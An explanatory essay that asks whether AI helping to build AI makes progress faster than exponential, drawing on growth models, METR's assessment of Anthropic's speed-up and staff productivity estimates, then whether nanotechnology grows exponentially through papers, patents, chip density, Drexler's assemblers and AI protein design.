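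## Does AI that helps build AI make growth faster than exponential?

AI now does a good deal of the work of building its successors, which may explain part of the recent speed-up. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, each improvement could take less time than the last. People who rely on forecasts based on past doubling times would then have less time to adapt than they expect.

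### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

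Good's argument shows how improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. If each machine took twice as long as its predecessor to design the next one, progress would slow down even though machines did all the work. Ray Solomonoff, another early AI theorist, raised the possibility of hyperbolic growth in 1985, and Genewein and colleagues credit him as the first to do so for AI that improves itself. They add that the feedback can begin before any machine outperforms every human, because AI that produces better training data for the next model already contributes to it.

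### When each step comes sooner

Economists usually describe research with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast time horizons:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 because two teams may discover the same thing, so doubling the effort can less than double the pace. β is positive if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

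In the simplest case, λ and β are both 1 and the level of technology is proportional to all the research ever done. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, technology also settles into exponential growth, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

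Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies AI's research output by 2ʳ, where r is the returns to research. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.07 | r = 1.5 |
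|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 10.9 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 9.9 | 3 |
| Time for ten doublings | 75 years | 10 years | 8.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Formula reaches infinity | never | never | after 21 years | after 3.4 years |

Growth fades when r is below 1, stays exponential when r is exactly 1, and is faster than exponential when r is above 1. Faster-than-exponential growth isn't necessarily sudden, though. At r = 1.07, the first few doublings take such similar amounts of time that nobody could use real data to distinguish them from ordinary exponential growth.

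### Ideas that get harder to find

The figure of an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity hasn't grown any faster. They estimate that research productivity, the economic growth that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years.

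This is strong evidence that β is positive, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Better wheat doesn't produce more wheat scientists, so farm research could grow only as fast as its funding. But if AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers. An explosion is possible if that workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates. A study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and others found 0.83, two studies of computer vision found 1.2 and 1.26, and a study of language models found 1.89. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1. Chess programs and image classifiers never did their own research, so the figures for those fields measure how hard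 ideas were to find, without showing what happens when software takes over the work.

### Cheaper work and new kinds of work

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the standard model treats the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do.

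Neither can sustain an explosion alone. If AI becomes very cheap but can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the other half. Research can then speed up by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it can't at all (σ = 0), the limit is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 10 when it does nine-tenths. At the paper's preferred value, σ = 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370. If AI instead learns new tasks without getting cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more of them, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

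An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so the table also gives the yearly factor.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
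| g_h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, ease of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of about 3.45. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, and efficiency returns were the lower in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only cover what published studies have found.

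The efficiency figure is a weighted combination of rates from four studies, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest rate would give efficiency returns of 0.1 and the highest would give 1.36. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing the other five inputs combined.

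The capability estimate is probably too high. Its value of k, which comes from 96 of METR's tasks, implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. At that rate, the roughly 20-fold growth in the horizon since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 would have automated 98 per cent of the work that remained then, but nothing like this has happened at the AI companies. METR's January tasks stop at about 30 hours, but real research includes projects that take months. Even so, the lowest value of k, with the other inputs unchanged, gives capability returns of about 1.4, so efficiency still looks like the tighter limit.

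### Research that waits for computers

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to an explosion. A researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to train some models to test it. If AI makes researchers ten times faster but the company doesn't get more chips, many of the extra ideas have to wait to be tested.

As a rough calculation, suppose labour and computing matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product, and that companies' computing has grown fourfold a year. Research effort has then grown faster than headcount, so the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.82. If the stock of chips stops growing, better AI can raise only the labour half of the formula, which cuts the returns to 0.41, and growth fades. If companies keep adding chips at a steady rate, progress stays exponential,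 but the feedback can't make it faster than exponential for long.

AI could get around the shortage of computing by choosing experiments better, catching mistakes before a run starts, or learning more from small models. Estimates of how easily labour can replace computing in AI research range from hardly at all to very easily, so this argument can't rule out an explosion either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

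METR has had the closest outside view of the feedback in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff used AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

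Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The estimate's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for errors in the models' scores (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Different assumptions about how difficulty varies across the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate varies this much because the index has no natural unit, and stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

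METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later speed-up. The results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, but Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models METR saw make a lasting change more likely.

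METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration.

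The public can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted information, including details of possible bottlenecks. The company told METR it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's own numbers are similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

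A doubled pace becomes faster-than-exponential growth only if the pace keeps rising, and one year of data can't show whether it will. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It requires returns well above 1, and neither Tadepalli's estimates nor METR's published evidence can establish that returns are that high.

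So far, AI at Anthropic mainly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". When AI only helps people, progress is still limited by how many people there are and how fast they can decide what to do next. As long as that is true, the feedback can raise the growth rate but is unlikely to keep raising it.

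### Why staff estimates can mislead

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it could mean that overall progress is only twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace. A model's ability depends on both training compute and better methods, which make training more efficient. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, as in Ho's best guess, efficiency has to grow 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and experiments, researchers have to work about seven times as fast, the square of 2.7. Faster progress also makes ideas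 harder to find sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times as fast, with wide uncertainty.

That calculation shows what a twofold speed-up would require, but it can't confirm that the employees are right. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models in the trial are now old, and METR (2026) found signs that newer ones do speed developers up, but developers may still overestimate the effect.

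Working faster also doesn't necessarily raise the value of the work by as much. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When a task becomes easy, people do more of it, including jobs that weren't worth the time before. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

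Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. If coding and other work contribute equally, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. If experiments are the other half of research, better methods arrive 1.7 times as fast. At the growth rates used above, overall ability improves only 1.4 times as fast. If half of the new code is padding, this last speedup falls to about 1.2 times.

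Some surveys support only weak conclusions. METR (2026) replied that a staff survey Anthropic had cited in its risk report earlier that year provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an outside organisation should run such surveys, and that the most useful answers would come from employees who understand exactly which kind of speed-up they are being asked about.

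### A century of progress in a few years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument from AI research to all of science and technology. They argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast, or at least twentyfold a year. Once AI's cognitive work matches that of all human researchers, total research effort would begin to grow at close to AI's rate.

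The growth model provides a rough estimate of how much research this would take. Suppose human research effort would otherwise grow by 4 per cent a year, or about 50-fold in a century. To fit the same progress into a decade, research effort has to be ten times higher at every stage, reaching about 500 times its starting level by the end of the decade. At twentyfold growth a year, AI could supply that in about two years. If laboratories, equipment and trials matter as much as thinking and keep growing by only 4 per cent a year, AI's work has to grow about 170,000-fold. That takes about four years at the same rate, so the forecast could still hold with a moderate bottleneck.

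A strict bottleneck would be much harder to get past. If a tenth of the work in a field can't go any faster, progress can speed up at most tenfold, however much AI contributes to the rest. Even if AI designed a drug in an afternoon, a trial that follows patients for five years would be no shorter. For the forecast to hold, AI would have to do nearly all research tasks, including running physical experiments, or simulate experiments well enough to avoid most of them. AI's work would also have to keep growing about twentyfold a year while money for new chips becomes scarcer. Mathematics and software need few physical experiments, so they could come close to the forecast long before medicine or materials do.

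Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a narrower forecast, for AI software alone, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They thought such an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, with about a one-in-five chance of compressing more than ten. In their model, progress slows again as software approaches the limits of what the available chips can do.

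Ege Erdil, whose study of chess programs found returns below 1, doubts that automating research alone would transform the economy. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he and Matthew Barnett argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to think, and that automating a researcher's whole job takes many abilities beyond abstract reasoning. They expect that by the time AI has all of these abilities, it will also be able to do most other jobs. On this view, growth speeds up because AI spreads through the whole economy and pays for more chips, factories and experiments, which takes longer than improving software.

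## Is nanotechnology growing exponentially?

Nanotechnology depends on factories and physical experiments much more than software does, so it won't necessarily have the same doubling times as AI. It also has no single growth rate, because the word covers sunscreen, computer chips and machines that nobody has built. The number of research papers grew quickly for two decades and now grows slowly. Transistor density, the best-measured part of the field, grew exponentially for about half a century but now takes roughly twice as long to double. Molecular manufacturing, the kind Drexler proposed, has no growth rate because it doesn't exist yet.

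### Research papers

StatNano, which compiles statistics on nanotechnology, counts the field's articles in the journal database Web of Science. Its *Nanotechnology Publications* reports that researchers published about 2.5 million articles from 2000 to 2022, including 230,000 in 2022. The yearly number grew by an average of about 12.6 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it every 5.8 years, but growth has slowed recently.

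StatNano's *Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024* (2025) gives a provisional total of 256,000 publications for 2024, about 4 per cent more than the year before. Two weeks later, StatNano's *World* gave 260,026, which puts growth closer to 5 per cent. At that rate, the annual count doubles in 14 years. StatNano's *Nanotechnology publications in 2025* gives a running total of 163,391, apparently to the end of July. If publications continued at the same monthly pace, the total for 2025 was about 270,000, or 4 per cent more than in 2024.

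Much of the recent growth in nanotechnology articles comes from scientific publishing growing in general. StatNano's *Top 20 Countries in Publishing Nano Articles in 2021* counts nearly 202,000 nanotechnology articles, about 8.2 per cent of all articles in the database. By 2024 the share was 8.9 per cent. Over those three years, the number of nanotechnology articles rose by 29 per cent, while the total number of articles rose by about 19 per cent.

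The number of nanotechnology articles published each year in leading journals may have stopped growing. StatNano's *Nanotechnology publications in Q1 journals (Article)* covers the most-cited quarter of journals in each subject. The world total in these journals rose from about 102,000 in 2020 to 131,000 in 2022, then slipped to 130,000 in 2023. China accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the rise between 2020 and 2023. American output peaked in 2018 and had fallen by a fifth by 2023.

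Paper counts mainly measure effort. *Global nanotechnology development from 1991 to 2012* (Chen, 2013) found that funding from the US National Science Foundation was followed by more papers and patents on the subjects it supported. If a government doubles its grants and gets twice as many papers, each paper may add no more than before. *Facts and figures on materials science and nanotechnology progress and investment* (Talebian, Rodrigues and colleagues) says that nanotechnology "could experience an exponential growth" with the right incentives, which is a hope about future policy. It also stresses how heavily the field depends on government money.

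The counts also depend on what scientists call their work. A chemist who writes "nanoparticle" where an older colleague wrote "colloid" adds to the count without doing anything new. Ouellette (2015), in *Economic Growth and Breakthrough Innovations*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), notes that Roman glassmakers used tiny particles of gold and silver and that chemists were making nanoparticles in bulk by the mid-nineteenth century. DNA is about two nanometres wide, so much of biology also qualifies as nanotechnology.

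### Patents

Patents are closer to products than papers are, but patent counts depend even more on how nanotechnology is defined. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US nanotechnology programme, cites a keyword search that found more than 8,600 nanotechnology patents issued in the United States in 2003. The National Science Board's *USPTO patents granted in microstructural and nanotechnology, by region, country, or economy* (2018) counts 905 US patents for the same year.

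Counting the patents of nanotechnology companies doesn't solve the problem. The National Research Council also describes a survey of 599 American companies that supplied nanotechnology. They held 25,372 patents, but only 8 per cent of these concerned nanotechnology.

Growth rates are more comparable than totals, as long as each count uses one definition throughout. The table uses figures from the National Science Board, StatNano's *Nanotechnology Patents in USPTO* (2022), and WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) and *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

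| What is counted | Period | Number per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents, narrow definition | 2000–2014 | 484 to 1,668 | 9.2% |
| US patents, narrow definition | 2014–2016 | 1,668 to 1,245 | −13.6% |
| US patents, broad definition | 2014–2021 | about 10,000 in recent years | 1.7% |
| Applications worldwide, narrow definition | 2013–2023 | 4,600 to 5,715 | 2.2% |
| International applications, narrow definition | 2021–2025 | 440 to 373 | −4.0% |

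Patent applications across all fields grew by 4.5 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023, so nanotechnology's share of them fell, as WIPO defines the field. Applications in computer technology grew by 10.3 per cent a year.

China may be an exception. StatNano's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) describes a Chinese report that used keywords to find 1.078 million nanotechnology patents worldwide from 2000 to 2025, of which China held 43 per cent. The worldwide total averages more than 40,000 a year, several times as many as WIPO's narrow definition would suggest. But a 26-year total can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, and the article warns against using patent counts to measure strength.

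Schmoch and Thielmann, of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, noticed the slowdown early. In *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (2012), they searched for patents in three ways and found a recent decline with each. The broadest search, which included inventions where nanotechnology was only one element, showed a rise until 2007 and a dip in 2009. Annual growth in papers had dropped from 22 per cent in 2001–2002 to 9 per cent.

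They compared this with a pattern that Schmoch found in 22 of 44 complex technologies. Patents first boom while scientists and companies explore what might be possible, then fall when sales disappoint. A second boom begins once someone solves the problems that held products back. For industrial robots, computer control solved those problems. Robot patents first peaked about 15 years after the earliest visible activity, and the second boom started about ten years after that.

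Schmoch and Thielmann expected a shorter and shallower dip for nanotechnology, because governments were still paying for research and companies wanted the products. They may have been too optimistic. A second boom should have been under way ten years after the 2007–2009 peak, but applications worldwide were slightly lower in 2023 than in 2018. They were more clearly right about the obstacle, which was that laboratories could make impressive materials but factories often couldn't make them in large quantities at a moderate price.

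Forecasts of nanotechnology's market value have the same definition problem as the patents. The highest forecast Schmoch and Thielmann cite was nearly $3 trillion by 2015, about 15 per cent of the world's production of goods. Such figures include the full price of any product with a nanotechnology component. In one consultancy's breakdown, sales of basic nanomaterials were 0.5 per cent of sales of the finished products. At that ratio, a $500 phone containing $2.50 worth of nanomaterials would add $500 to the total.

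Even a perfect patent count would be a poor measure of technical progress. According to WIPO, semiconductor patent applications grew by only 0.7 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023, while phone chips became eight times as dense in roughly the same decade.

### Moore's law as nanotechnology

Chipmakers print transistors by coating a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projecting a pattern onto it, etching away what the pattern exposes and repeating this for dozens of layers. Shrinking every feature to 70 per cent of its former length and width cuts each transistor's area to about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the same chip. The most advanced factories now use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

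The transistor densities that companies advertise usually describe their most tightly packed circuits, so finished chips give a fairer comparison. The table shows the number of transistors per unit of chip area for Intel's first microprocessor and for four of Apple's phone processors, each of which was Apple's first on a new manufacturing process.

| Year | Chip | Name of process | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² |
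|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 10 micrometres | 2,300 | 12 | 0.0002 |
| 2014 | Apple A8 | 20 nanometres | 2 billion | 89 | 22 |
| 2018 | Apple A12 | 7 nanometres | 6.9 billion | 83 | 83 |
| 2020 | Apple A14 | 5 nanometres | 11.8 billion | 88 | 134 |
| 2023 | Apple A17 Pro | 3 nanometres | 19 billion | 104 | 183 |

Density doubled about every 2.6 years from 1971 to 2014. Moore's law has a shorter doubling time, two years, because it describes the number of components on a chip, and chips also got bigger. Density doubled every 2.1 years from 2014 to 2018, and every 4.4 years from 2018 to 2023. Five chips are too few to determine these rates exactly, but the slowdown is too large to be explained by which phones Apple sold.

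The newest generation of chips continues this trend. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It advertised a density at least 15 per cent higher than that of its main 3-nanometre process for a chip with a typical mix of circuits. On an exponential scale, that is about a fifth of a doubling, a little over two years after the previous generation. TSMC put more emphasis on power use, which is 25 to 30 per cent lower at the same speed.

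The names of chip processes make the slowdown hard to see. They once referred to a real length on the chip, but for decades they have only labelled successive generations, and nothing on a 2-nanometre chip has to measure 2 nanometres. The industry's 2021 roadmap projected about 45 nanometres between neighbouring transistor gates for that generation, and 20 nanometres between the closest wires. On the A17 Pro, a "3-nanometre" chip, the average area per transistor, including its share of wiring and empty space, is that of a square 74 nanometres on a side.

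If process names were actual lengths, going from 7 to 2 nanometres would have made chips twelve times as dense. TSMC advertised gains of about 1.8-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.15-fold along the way, which multiply to 3.3. Over the seven and a half years between the two processes, that is one doubling every 4.3 years, close to the rate for Apple's chips. The comparison is only approximate because TSMC's last figure covers whole chips, while the other two cover only logic, the circuits that calculate.

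Logic still shrinks faster than memory. TSMC's smallest on-chip memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre process. This memory takes up much of a processor's area, so the whole chip shrinks less than the logic does.

The fall in the cost of a transistor has slowed even more than the fall in its size. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated what a chipmaker would charge for the same number of transistors on successive processes. The price fell from $2,433 on the 90-nanometre process of 2004 to $453 on the 28-nanometre process of 2011, halving about every three years. It then took seven years to halve again, to $233 on the 7-nanometre process, and rose slightly to $238 on the 5-nanometre process.

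These are modelled prices, and older processes get cheaper as factories pay off their equipment. But press reports put a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000, compared with about $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer in Khan and Mann's model. That is a 77 per cent increase in price for perhaps 57 per cent more transistors. Transistors have not become much cheaper, but AI chips have kept getting cheaper per calculation, partly because designers use the transistors better.

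Chipmakers can get around the limits of shrinking by building upwards. Samsung's first stacked flash memory had 24 layers of cells in 2013, and SK Hynix began producing a 321-layer version in late 2024. The number of layers doubled about every three years, while the cells hardly needed to shrink. Kurzweil described this kind of jump to a new S-curve. Stacking has worked much better for memory than for processors, though, because processors give off more heat and are harder to stack.

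### Drexler's assemblers

Printing removes or deposits billions of atoms at a time. Drexler's molecular manufacturing would instead build things up from molecules, using machines he called "assemblers" that would follow a program specifying where each bond formed. His main evidence that this could work was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that follows genetic instructions to join amino acids one by one into proteins.

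Assemblers could in principle multiply exponentially by copying themselves, as Joy feared. Drexler imagined one that makes a copy in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. They would weigh a tonne within a day and more than the Earth within two, if the raw materials didn't run out long before.

This calculation correctly shows how fast a copying machine could multiply, but not how soon anyone could build one. Until the first one is built, progress depends on ordinary research, which could be fast or slow. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler also argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves in the open. Fixed equipment in a factory could make more equipment, as machine tools already do.

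### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, and its fingers, also made of atoms, wouldn't fit into the space. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

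Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. His machines would hold a molecule by one end and press the other, reactive end against the workpiece. Enzymes and ribosomes also guide reactions without holding every atom, so the fat-fingers objection would imply that life is impossible too.

The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. He asked how a water-based system could make steel, silicon chips or anything else that living things don't make. Drexler replied that his factories would use machinery instead of enzymes and wouldn't need water. Smalley thought this brought back the original problem, since pushing two molecules together usually doesn't make them react as intended.

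Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley's question about chemistry was a good one. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions to build with molecules. However, it makes chains from about twenty kinds of similar building blocks, and the chains then fold up in water. That is very different from making stiff, diamond-like parts in a vacuum. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) has detailed calculations for such parts, but calculations couldn't settle whether the reactions would work reliably enough.

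The US National Research Council reached much the same view in its 2006 review, after Congress asked it whether molecular self-assembly could manufacture materials and devices. The committee found no basis for reliably predicting the range of reactions such systems could use, or their speed, error rates or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally, and did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible.

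### Atoms, DNA and proteins since then

Researchers could see atoms long before they could build with them. According to Ouellette, an electron microscope of 1938 could resolve details of 40 nanometres, and researchers first saw single atoms with one in 1970. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer at IBM built the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981. It moves a very sharp tip across a surface and measures the current between the two. In 1989 Don Eigler, also at IBM, used one to drag xenon atoms into place to spell the company's name.

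Eigler's letters consisted of 35 atoms. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data, about 8,000 bits, by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Going from 35 to 8,000 in 27 years means a doubling every 3.4 years, but two record-setting experiments are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks were different. Both also took place on clean surfaces at very low temperatures, with loosely held atoms that slide easily, whereas building a solid object requires strong bonds in three dimensions.

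Even if that rate were real, it would be far too slow. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Getting there from 8,000 would take 72 doublings, or almost 250 years at 3.4 years each. Drexler's plan therefore needs enormous numbers of machines working at once, and no experiment has come close to that.

Chemists have made more progress by letting molecules assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, a method of folding a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape, about 100 nanometres across, by adding some 200 short strands that pin particular parts of it together. By 2017 a group in Munich was joining such shapes into structures of up to 1.2 gigadaltons, over 200 times the mass of a single origami. Other researchers have built electrically controlled DNA arms that swing and DNA walkers that sort molecules.

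DNA structures can place thousands of molecules at once, to within a few nanometres, faster than any microscope tip can. But they are soft and contain many defects, and most need a salty liquid. Their mass has grown largely through repetition of the same parts, so their complexity has grown less than their mass.

In 2013, David Leigh and colleagues at the University of Manchester made a machine that is closer to an assembler. It is a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them and joins them into a short chain. It took hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds several every second. The order is also built into the thread, so a different product requires a new thread.

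Designed proteins are probably the most important advance, and the closest to Drexler's original plan. In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, he proposed protein design as the way to early molecular machines. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature. By 2022 the group had designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a rotor, though without a motor to drive them. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

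No published series measures the growth of molecular manufacturing. Such a series would have to track the same quantity over time, such as the number of reliable bonds a programmable machine makes per second, or the size of the largest object built to an exact atomic plan. Researchers have reported separate achievements with different materials and purposes. These achievements show progress over forty years, but they can't be used to determine whether it is exponential or to calculate a doubling time for nanobots.

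### How other technologies compare

Christopher Magee, Anuraag Singh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have compared how fast different technologies improve. Magee's group first collected measurements of performance for 28 technologies, such as the energy that a battery stores per kilogram, and fitted an exponential to each. Yearly improvement ranged from about 3 per cent for electric motors, which doubles performance in 23 years, to 65 per cent for optical telecommunications, which doubles it in 17 months.

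Most technologies have no such measurements, so Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate their improvement rates in *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (2021). They sorted US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields. Patents cite earlier patents, forming chains of citations, and a patent is central if many chains pass through it. A patent can look central just because of its age or field, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomly rearranged citation networks. They then averaged the results for each field.

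Among the 30 or so technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster. The researchers used this relationship to predict a rate for every other field. They reasoned that a technology improves quickly when it can draw on advances in many others, and that central patents are a sign of this. The relationship is a correlation, though, and the prediction for an individual field can be far off.

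The slowest field in the study was mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles, which improves by 1.9 per cent a year and takes 37 years to double in performance. The fastest was a kind of software for exchanging information across several channels, which improves by 228.8 per cent a year and doubles in seven months. Most fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year. Integrated circuits have a predicted rate of 42 per cent, and nearly all the fields with higher rates consist mainly of software.

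These results count against the idea that technology in general is improving as fast as computing. Nanotechnology has no place of its own in the ranking because no single measure of performance applies to a sunscreen, a drug carrier and a memory chip. Adding nanomaterials to a product doesn't make it improve as fast as chips, which are near the top for physical technologies. Solar panels, for example, increasingly rely on nanoscale layers and have improved by around 10 per cent a year.

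Even for chips, the patent-based rate may be out of date. The density of Apple's processors rose by only 17 per cent a year from 2018 to 2023, less than half the 42 per cent estimated from patents. The method assumes that each field improves at a constant rate, so it can't detect such a slowdown.

### Whether AI is speeding it up

AI has helped most with protein design. RFdiffusion, a program that Baker's group released in 2023, generates new proteins much as image generators make pictures. About 19 per cent of its designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked in the laboratory, compared with well under 1 per cent for earlier methods. In tests reported in 2025, another program, BindCraft, had an average success rate of 46 per cent across its targets.

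The jump from 19 to 46 per cent isn't a clean measure of progress, because the targets differed. But both results mean that a laboratory can now test a few dozen designs instead of thousands. Baker's group also used AI in 2025 to design working enzymes from scratch, which is harder because an enzyme must hold its target correctly through several steps of a reaction. A protein that sticks to a virus is still very far from a programmable factory, but Drexler's first plan called for these protein-design skills.

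For nanomaterials, robots matter as much as software. Researchers at North Carolina State University built Rainbow, a laboratory in which AI chooses recipes for tiny light-emitting crystals and robots make and test them. In 2025 they reported that it could run up to 1,000 experiments a day. Another system there continuously changes the recipe as the chemicals flow through a tube, measuring the results throughout. For quantum dots, which are semiconductor particles a few nanometres wide, it collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods.

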